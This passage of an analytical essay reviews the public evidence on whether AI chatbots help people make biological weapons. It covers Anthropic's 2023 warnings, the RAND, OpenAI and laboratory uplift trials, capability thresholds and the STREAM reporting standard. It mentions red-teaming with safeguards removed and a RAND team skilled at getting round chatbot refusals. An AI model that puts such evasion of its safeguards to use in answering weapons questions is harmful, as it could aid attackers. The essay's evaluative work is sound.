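| An overview of AI and biological misuse | AI could make known weapons easier for non-experts to obtain | Speculation, which the overview itself described as such; it left open whether chatbots teach better than search engines |
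| An exercise in which students questioned chatbots | AI could reduce the expertise that dangerous research requires | No comparison group |

The student exercise mattered most. Three groups of students without scientific training asked several chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named candidate viruses and described ways to obtain them. No group tried the same task with a search engine. 1a3orn ran a few searches and easily found most of the alarming material, but this was also a poor test, since the blogger already knew what to look for.

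The blogger 1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements as the best of the cited evidence, although nobody outside the company could see the data. 1a3orn concluded that none of the other cited work could have shown that open models were safe, because none of it included the necessary comparison, which Anthropic had not yet run either.

Readers corrected the post in turn, pointing out that the policy paper did not call for a ban on existing open models. A footnote said that the paper did not claim these models were already too risky or make any prediction about the next generation. 1a3orn answered that an earlier page called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. The blogger had overstated the recommendation, and the paper was unclear about which models it meant.

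1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, had funded much of the cited work. A commenter whose employer received Open Philanthropy funding replied that the foundation had almost never asked for particular research. The funding gave readers a reason to check the work, but the missing comparison group is a flaw regardless of who funded it.

The blogger also reviewed a follow-up study, in which people with some training in biology questioned Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model after the researchers had removed its safeguards. This study also had no search-engine group. One of the researchers replied that such a group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, but that the team had considered one and decided against it. The researcher added that the team could perhaps still run one, because it had left most of the dangerous detail out of the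 paper. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, later made the same criticism, that the study had no comparison with information widely available on the internet.

1a3orn caught a smaller problem by comparing two versions of the study. Critics had objected that the researchers trained the model on published virology papers and then blamed it for containing that information. The second version stated that this training had added no information to the model, but reported no experiment to support this claim. Nobody could check Anthropic's 2023 tests this way because there was no paper with versions to compare.

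### How one finding became several

Many of the policy paper's sources on biological risk drew on the same student exercise, though a reader might have taken them as separate evidence. The paper cited the exercise directly, and also cited the biosecurity meeting's statement and the overview of misuse, both of which cited the exercise. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited it in its survey of catastrophic risks as evidence that chatbots could provide step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens, a much stronger claim than the exercise could support.

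Anthropic's unpublished result spread in a similar way. The policy paper cited the company's blog post and a Washington Post article on Amodei's testimony, but both described the same tests, and Anthropic's post mentioned the testimony. The policy paper reported Anthropic's view that the effect was small at the time, but on another page it said that red-teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk", which is easy to read as a finding about the model people were then using.

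OpenAI, a rival developer, also cited the result. Its January 2024 report, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, listed published studies in which models had shared information relevant to biological threats, and added that statements from Anthropic indicated "similar findings". OpenAI worded this carefully and insisted in the same report on measuring risk against existing resources. But the report placed an unpublished finding beside published ones, and a hurried reader could easily count it as another study.

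The official in the earlier examples began 10 per cent sure that chatbots give attackers substantial uplift and reached 14 per cent after one successful demonstration. If five documents cite that demonstration and she treats each as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times and ends up about 46 per cent sure, although she has evidence from only one demonstration. A large controlled comparison, which nobody had run, would have taken her to 47 per cent.

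A reader can avoid counting the same finding twice by tracing each citation to the people who did the testing and counting tests instead of documents. This takes an afternoon when the work is published. When a result is withheld, the citations lead only to a press statement, so the reader can see that two documents share a source but can't judge how good that source is.

In a December 2023 letter to NIST, members of the House science committee complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism (quoted in Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). They were writing about the whole field, not about biology. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that a run of newspaper headlines on chatbots and bioweapons had by then left the impression that any malicious actor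 could obtain sophisticated weapons.

### Objections that needed no access

Critics could also question whether the test results justified the warning. In her November 2023 article, Matsakis judged that there was not yet enough evidence that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. RAND had not released the final results of the best study she knew of. She could compare Casagrande's impression of the models with his critics' published research, but because Anthropic declined to comment further, she could not examine what had given him that impression.

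She also noted that an attacker who received a good answer would still have to make the agent in a laboratory, keep it stable and find a way to spread it, and could not predict how it would behave in a population. Matsakis found that AI researchers worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned these difficulties, although biosecurity specialists raised them readily.

One of those specialists was Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the US and Soviet weapons programmes. She argues that such work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she describes a weapon that Soviet scientists designed in Russia and sent to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant's staff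 had detailed protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until members of the original team came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years, and production took five years in all.

She argues that some of this knowledge belongs to a team as a whole, and that much of it disappears when the team breaks up. A secret programme has extra trouble, because people hiding from the police cannot easily organise themselves to learn. She also argues that beginners cannot tell when a chatbot's instructions are wrong. A summary of her views from George Mason University (2024) adds that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

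Her argument did not depend on seeing Gryphon's results, because Gryphon had tested answers, and she claims that even perfect answers are a small part of the work. But her best cases are state programmes that tried to produce weapons on a large scale, and an attacker with a contagious agent might need much less. The history also cannot show how much a patient tutor, available at every step, would help a person who is learning by practice.

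Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that some knowledge may seem tacit only because people need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind. His group had written a test of laboratory troubleshooting meant to probe hands-on knowledge, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. This is good evidence that text can convey more practical knowledge than many people assumed, although the test measured advice that nobody had to carry out.

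### A verdict on the public evidence

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published the most systematic outside review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, in 2024. They asked whether the accounts of how AI might raise biological risk were sound and whether the methods for testing them were robust. They judged the research to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness, and concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns. They found no study connecting better access to information with the later steps of making and spreading a weapon.

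Secrecy limited what the reviewers could assess. Their table of four studies in which people questioned chatbots lists the number and expertise of participants in Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude 3 as "not specified". RAND had not named the models it used. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift", and the table marks its statistical significance as unclear, but the caption counts the test among studies that found a non-significant increase. Anthropic had not reported whether the increase was significant, so the caption goes beyond what it reported.

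They also noticed that Gryphon had been involved in three of the four studies, so the published literature and the 2023 briefings relied partly on the same people. A mistake in Gryphon's approach could therefore have affected most of the evidence at once, and outsiders could not examine the approach closely enough to rule that out. The overlap doesn't show bias, since two of those three studies reported no statistically significant advantage for people with a model.

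Peppin works for the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models, and one co-author works for Mistral, which releases models openly. Both companies stood to lose from strict rules, so an official should treat their interest as she would treat Anthropic's. Unlike with Anthropic's findings, though, a sceptical reader can look up every study that Peppin and colleagues cite. They also wrote that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as a dismissal of future risk.

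Peppin and colleagues assessed public material, but Anthropic had formed its view partly from material that was not public, so their review could not settle the argument with the people giving the briefings. An official who had received a private briefing could accept the whole review and keep her opinion, and the reviewers could not show that she was wrong.

### What can fairly be said for the secrecy

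A company that had found something dangerous would have kept the details secret, because Gryphon's questions could have served as a guide to the hardest parts of the work. Silence therefore did not show that the evidence was weak, though critics sometimes wrote as if it did. An employee of SecureBio made this point in reply to 1a3orn, writing that people in the field had formed their views from a mix of things they could and could not share. The employee admitted that someone convinced by a misunderstood secret example would still be wrong.

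1a3orn agreed, and replied that an organisation wanting laws passed on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach". That meant publishing reasoning that outsiders could follow, stating what would count as evidence against it, and paying trusted opponents to work on the problem together. The SecureBio employee objected that democracies already pass laws on spying and nuclear secrets partly because of what intelligence agencies know. They do, but those agencies answer to legislators who can demand to see their files, and Anthropic had no such duty in 2023.

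The critics also did not need Gryphon's rubric to test whether a chatbot beats a search engine. A university could have run that comparison with beginners, a public chatbot and a harmless task of similar difficulty. The student exercise had used about a dozen people, so even a study several times larger would have been feasible. The RAND and OpenAI studies in Peppin's table made the comparison without Anthropic's material.

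Most of the sceptics reviewed other people's work instead of running experiments. It would be unfair to expect experiments from 1a3orn, an unpaid blogger, or Matsakis, a journalist, but the universities and foundations that doubted the warnings could have paid for some. The complaint that nobody could check Anthropic's claim is correct for the particular tests but overstated for the general question about AI and biological weapons.

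Independent tests could have confirmed Anthropic's warning much more easily than they could have refuted it. If beginners with Llama 2 had done better than beginners with a search engine, the result would have supported the warning, since Anthropic's model was probably stronger. If they had done no better, Anthropic could have replied that its own model was more capable or that its questions covered harder steps.

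### Reassurance that nobody can check

Critics of the 2023 briefings mostly suspected exaggeration, but withholding the results could equally have hidden an underestimate. Anthropic based both its alarm and its judgement that the effect was "likely small today" on the same unpublished work, and officials had no more means of checking the judgement than the alarm.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that reassurance is the greater danger. They say safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate tests, which may create "a false sense of security". They dispute reasoning like OpenAI's, described in Peppin's review, that its o1 models posed limited risk partly because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

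Brent and McKelvey dispute the argument from tacit knowledge by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also report that, in conversations they held with three 2024 models made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. In an earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they called for better tests but acknowledged that it might already be too late for these to make a difference.

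The paper's evidence has the same weakness as the 2023 demonstrations, because two knowledgeable readers judged the answers. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that a correct protocol was not enough for the staff at Stepnogorsk. But the paper does support the companies' point that critics could run tests themselves, since the researchers used models that anyone could access and published a conclusion that contradicted the developers' more reassuring one.

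Developers also lack information. Transformer's 2026 article quotes Anthropic's safety report on its Opus 4.6 model, which attributed the company's "limited understanding of the threat actors" partly to restrictions on access to information. Security agencies hold some of what is known about who might attempt an attack and what stops them. Anthropic therefore had test results but not all the facts needed to interpret them, and outside critics lacked both.

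By June 2026, Anthropic had publicly explained its concern about biological risk from AI more than once, including in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). That month, the newsletter writer Cremieux published *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post in which an anonymous biologist accused the company of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence. The biologist reviewed the biological tests listed in the safety report for Anthropic's Fable 5 model and asked what the inputs were, how the company had set up the tests and how it had marked the answers, none of which the report explained.

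The biologist then examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems that Anthropic does let outsiders inspect after a short application. One problem was to identify the human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were those of a mouse. Another was to identify the sample contaminated with a particular bacterium, but in the supposedly correct sample the biologist found a fungus and no sign of the bacterium. A third had two equally correct ways of writing the answer and did not specify which to use. The biologist found several such faults within an hour of opening the files.

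The post cites these faults as a reason to doubt the secret tests, but that inference is weak because BioMysteryBench measures skill in analysing data, and some of Anthropic's risk tests come from outside groups such as SecureBio. The biologist conceded that the secret tests might be fine and some of the criticisms mistaken. The writer's independence is also open to question, since the post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training material to AI laboratories and part of the argument comes from its founders' essays.

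Criticism from an anonymous critic with a possible conflict of interest would carry little weight if readers had to take it on trust, but anyone who obtains the files can look up the mouse genes. Anthropic can do the same and correct the answer. But if one of its unpublished tests of weapons-related knowledge had a wrong answer in its key, a good model would lose marks for being right, and the people most likely to notice would be the few who had written the test.

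## What later published studies say about the 2023 warnings

Since the 2023 briefings, researchers have run several studies comparing people using a chatbot with people using only the internet. The results mostly support Anthropic's statement that the effect was small in 2023, but they do not settle its forecast that the effect would become dangerous within two to three years.

### RAND's planning experiment

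*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports the final results of the experiment that RAND ran with Gryphon. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams assigned to each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, either model A or model B, which RAND did not name. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. Nobody did any laboratory work.

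Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology, and four judged the practical side of carrying out an attack. RAND multiplied a plan's two scores and took the square root to get its viability score, so a plan with good biology but hopeless execution would still score badly. The experts first scored the plans alone, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and scored the plans again.

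The table gives the average scores, with p-values in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a gap between the chatbot teams and the internet-only teams at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Score | Internet only | Model A | Model B | Both models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
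| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 (0.68) | 3.13 (0.22) | 3.38 (0.37) |
| Operation | 3.06 | 3.94 (0.14) | 2.81 (0.56) | 3.38 (0.41) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (0.87) | 2.96 (0.25) | 3.30 (0.64) |

Teams with a chatbot did slightly worse overall than teams without one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. No plan was good enough for an attacker to use. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

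That conclusion is firmer than 12 teams can support. The researchers estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point. To detect a difference of 0.22 points, they would have needed a sample ten times larger, or 120 teams with 360 people. The study could easily have missed an effect of the size Anthropic had called "likely small today". RAND wrote carefully in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk", but its press release was less careful. Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the researchers had tested only planning.

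RAND's experiment also used models with safeguards, whereas Anthropic had warned about a model without them. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the internet. Model B gave more information, but its users had to check its answers, which slowed them down. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models without safeguards.

Partway through, the researchers saw that teams were struggling to get useful help, so they added a team with extensive experience of chatbots, including getting round refusals, but no background in biology or operations. This team scored 5.24 for viability, the highest of all, compared with an average of 2.81 for the two ordinary teams with chatbots on the same scenario. According to the chat logs, the team got its biology mainly from careful reading of published scientific papers and did not rely on the model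 for the central parts of its operation. This suggests that its high score did not come from skill at getting dangerous help out of a chatbot.

The late team's high score is also less reliable than it looks. Because the team started and finished after the others, only four experts marked its plan, and they never met to discuss it. Discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar deduction, the late team would have scored about 4.7 and come second.

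RAND added two more teams, whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots. Both teams had chatbots, but they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues inferred that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. That inference is reasonable, but no similar team worked with only the internet, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had helped these less qualified people.

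### The version the Senate heard

In October 2023, the same three researchers' preliminary report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, left the effect on operations to future research. In December, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a chatbot had planned operations "significantly better".

His summary and the published results both describe similar teams working with and without a chatbot, report no significant difference in the science, and include the caveat that there were few teams. As he said, teams with chatbots did better on operations, scoring 0.31 points higher on average. But the p-value for that gap is 0.41, which means a gap at least that large would appear about four times in ten if chatbots made no difference. All of the advantage came from model A. Teams with model B planned operations slightly worse than teams with only the internet.

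Other ways of analysing the published scores do not support the claim either. Testing only for an improvement, and only with model A, would halve its p-value from 0.14 to 0.07, which is still not significant. Adding the late team of chatbot specialists would raise the overall advantage on operations to 0.49 points, well within what chance could produce. Casagrande may have seen the experts' first marks, from before they met, or he may have used "significantly" loosely, but both explanations are guesses. He did call the finding preliminary, but a senator who relied on his statement would have believed for at least a month that a controlled experiment had found an advantage in planning attacks, when the final results contained no such finding.

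This is the clearest case in which outsiders can check a private expert's summary against the published scores. It does not show that Casagrande also overstated the results of Gryphon's own tests, but it is a reason to ask for the numbers behind a word like "significantly". RAND's readers could also check smaller claims. Mouton and colleagues wrote that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years had involved a biological weapon, which they gave as 0.0001 per cent. The correct figure is about 0.017 per cent, more than 100 times higher but still tiny.

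### OpenAI's experiment and its critics

OpenAI's experiment, also published in January 2024, was larger. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, which OpenAI largely withheld as too dangerous to share.

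Graders from Gryphon marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. On accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and reported that it was not statistically significant.

The biologists gained more than the students, but they used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time on its refusals. The experiment therefore can't show whether expertise or the missing safeguards explained the biologists' larger gain.

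Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, disputed the finding that the gain was not significant. His objection concerned the Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution against false alarms. If a researcher runs ten independent tests and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To reduce that risk, the correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI had compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 comparisons, each result would have needed a p-value below 0.001, which is very hard to reach with 25 people on each side of a comparison.

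Marcus argued that this correction suits researchers who search through many unrelated outcomes. He said OpenAI needed only one test because it was asking one question, chosen beforehand: whether a chatbot made people more accurate. OpenAI had admitted in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy. Marcus based his argument on this footnote and OpenAI's published charts, and did not rerun the data.

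He was right about the main point, but two of his supporting arguments are weak. He noted that more biologists with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score on each of the five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include the stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent like coin tosses.

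Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and described the GPT-4 group as four times more likely to succeed. If the five successes had been distributed at random among the 50 people, the GPT-4 group would have had at least four of them about 17 per cent of the time. He recommended a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers would specify in advance, which would also stop a company or its critic from choosing the test after seeing the results.

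Walsh raised a different problem with the scoring. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so a person who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 mostly helped with later steps, some of that help would not have shown up in the scores.

OpenAI had itself made some of the critics' points. Its staff wrote that statistical tests mainly guard against false alarms, although in this field a missed danger could do far more harm, and that nobody yet knew how large an increase would matter. Officials should therefore not take "not significant" to mean "safe". The most natural reading of the study is that an unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped trained biologists a little to find and write down relevant information. The experiment did not test whether that would help anyone make a weapon.

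OpenAI and Marcus disagreed about how to interpret numbers that both could see, whereas Anthropic published no scores in 2023. OpenAI also kept most of its tasks and marking scheme secret, but this hardly affected the dispute.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Neither experiment involved laboratory work, which critics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considered the real obstacle. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours each weekday on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to choose materials from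 a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked chatbots for the other 76. The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous content. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers registered their main measure before the participants started work.

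That measure was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is negligible, and two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed it.

So few people succeeded that the trial could miss a large effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to finish. Given the success rate they saw, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if chatbots doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if chatbots tripled them.

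The official in the earlier invented example was 14 per cent sure of substantial uplift after seeing the box of test tubes. If she takes substantial uplift to mean a doubling of the odds, a trial like this would find nothing 64 per cent of the time if chatbots had that effect, and about 95 per cent of the time if they made no difference. The result should therefore lower her belief only to about 10 per cent. If she means a tripling, it should fall to about 4 per cent.

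The other measures lean in the chatbots' favour. In the group with chatbots, 68.8 per cent grew cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, the team estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Under the team's statistical model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, so chatbots might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

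Hong and colleagues did this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned result. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval that also includes no effect. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 1.4 three times, once for each core task, and conclude that a chatbot makes overall success almost three times as likely.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, those with chatbots came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Chatbots gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants who used the chatbots most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

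The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. The very low success rate supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that instructions are a small part of the work. But more than half of the people without a chatbot learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a teacher.

The trial was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, but harder because participants had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

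The main funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics. Each had a representative on the board that approved publication, although Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was helping to sponsor a laboratory study through the Forum with Sentinel Bio, almost certainly this one. A disappointing result for chatbots does not obviously suit Anthropic, which had warned of the danger, though it may suit developers who want fewer rules. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which protects readers against either interest better than guessing at motives would.

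### Anthropic's stronger protections

Anthropic's policy is to apply stronger protections when its models reach capability thresholds, levels of ability that it defines in advance. The first threshold for biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic calls the corresponding protections AI Safety Level 3.

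Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) describes small trials in which the company's employees and outside participants wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those using Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company concluded that its models could not reliably guide a beginner through the key practical steps, but were getting closer to being able to.

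Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the Level 3 protections, which include filters that block a narrow range of dangerous answers. It called this a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

Anthropic described its main evidence in September 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans. According to Anthropic, participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic had found no uplift in a 2024 laboratory trial, but only eight people took part and the tasks were basic.

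Anthropic presented its planning trials as an update to RAND's result, made with much better models. The models had improved, but two other differences between the experiments would favour the chatbot in Anthropic's trials. Anthropic had removed its models' safeguards, while RAND's models refused questions. RAND's teams also had seven weeks, compared with two days in Anthropic's trials. One RAND team had remarked that its chatbot "just saves time". Saving time matters much more with two days than with seven weeks, so some of the gap Anthropic measured may have come from the deadline. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain for an attacker with more time.

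Outsiders could not examine how the company had decided what counted as dangerous. The most useful independent assessment was Ho and Berg (2025), *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in June 2025. It reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. One example came from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the score that people achieved with only the internet, which was 25 per cent, and treated a fivefold increase as a sign of significant extra risk. That would require a score of 125 per cent, and Ho and Berg could not tell whether a score above 100 was possible. Anthropic could have published the range of possible scores without helping an attacker.

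Ho and Berg found that question-and-answer tests were the most common kind, and that models had quickly reached top marks on most of the published ones. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model poses little extra risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because practical work involves much that a quiz leaves out. They considered SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting the most informative. Companies described their unpublished tests so briefly that Ho and Berg could do little more than take the results on trust. They thought secrecy about dangerous content could explain only part of this brevity. They also pointed out that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work for them.

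They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its protections. These judgements are compatible because the tests showed that the danger was plausible without establishing it, and Anthropic's rule required protections once the company could no longer rule the danger out.

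Doubt is enough to trigger a rule of that kind, so its activation is weaker evidence of danger than an official might think. A company with poor tests can rule out less and will have to activate its protections sooner than a company with good tests, even if their models are identical. The decision does show that Anthropic was willing to accept some burden because of its own warning. That makes it more believable that the company meant what it had told the Senate, but it isn't evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

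By February 2026 Anthropic no longer described the protections as only a precaution. According to Transformer, it released Claude Opus 4.6 with Level 3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", which meant it treated the model as past the threshold. The model had demonstrated those capabilities in tests, however, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Transformer also reported that when Google and Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from their newest models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused beginners because they gave too little detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

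### How the 2023 forecast turned out

Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. The evidence supports some of his claims more strongly than others.

He was right that the models would improve quickly, and chatbots have become more reliable on questions about practical biology. On SecureBio's troubleshooting test, Claude went from below the level of expert virologists to well above it within a year. Anthropic's planning trials point the same way, subject to the reservations about their design.

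The claim that the systems would fill in every missing piece fared worse, at least at the start of the period. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025, almost exactly when the period began, using leading models without the filters. This is the best test of Amodei's forecast so far, because it comes close to the case he described, in which developers add no safeguards. The models made mistakes on one of the central tasks, and almost 95 per cent of the beginners who had them did not complete the core sequence. Stronger models may still have filled the gaps before July 2026, since the trial only tested models from the first weeks of the period.

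The forecast of a "substantial risk" is harder to judge because Amodei gave no probability and named no test. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a danger it could not rule out in May 2025 was a substantial risk. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic was assessing its own forecast, using planning trials it designed and a threshold it set. The published evidence shows that the trend was real, but the predicted result remains unproven.

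Casagrande's more specific forecast did not hold up. He had expected the models of 2024 to make few enough mistakes to support a multi-step scientific programme, unless someone prevented it. In March 2025 Anthropic still found that every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. That summer, beginners in Hong's trial were still getting wrong DNA sequences from models one generation newer.

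## Publishing the method while withholding dangerous content

Marcus's dispute with OpenAI showed that outsiders can argue about a test's results without seeing its questions. The content of a test is its questions, the correct answers and the model's replies. Its method includes the number of questions, who marked the answers, which model was tested and how often it was right. A developer can keep the content private and still publish nearly all of the method. In 2023 Anthropic withheld both the content and most of the method.

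### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, researchers from METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford proposed a checklist for such publication. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society before setting the criteria.

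| Category | Criteria | What a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would be strong evidence for or against it, and one example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking scheme, who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed |
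| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques that testers used to draw out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to weigh the results before release, and any disagreements |

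A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its higher standard. For agreement between graders, the minimum is to state whether agreement was high, and full credit requires a statistic, such as one that corrects for chance agreement. A fact counts only if it appears in the report itself, so that readers don't have to collect evidence from several places. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion.

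A developer loses no credit for withholding a detail it considers too dangerous to publish, provided its report confirms that it showed that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body. This makes it harder to use danger as an excuse. In 2023, Anthropic could call its details highly sensitive without anyone outside the company having to confirm this publicly.

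The standard also shows how to publish part of a question, using an invented example with the names and technical steps blacked out. A reader can still see that a good answer needed about a thousand words of technical detail and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test. In another invented example, three graders mark each question without knowing whether a person or a model answered it. They disagree on 23 per cent of the questions and exclude 7 per cent after discussion. These figures would be unlikely to help an attacker, but they would help an official judge how far to trust a score.

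### How three companies' reports compared

Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports that companies had published before it existed. The paper is by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write the standard. They chose the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

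The count is out of 23 criteria because some of the 28 are alternatives, and no more than 23 can apply to any one test. Taken together, the reports met 16 of the 23 at least in part, including eight in full, and no report met the other seven at all. OpenAI's best-reported single test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see progress but couldn't judge how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added the published scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of SecureBio's laboratory troubleshooting test, so that comparison was uneven.

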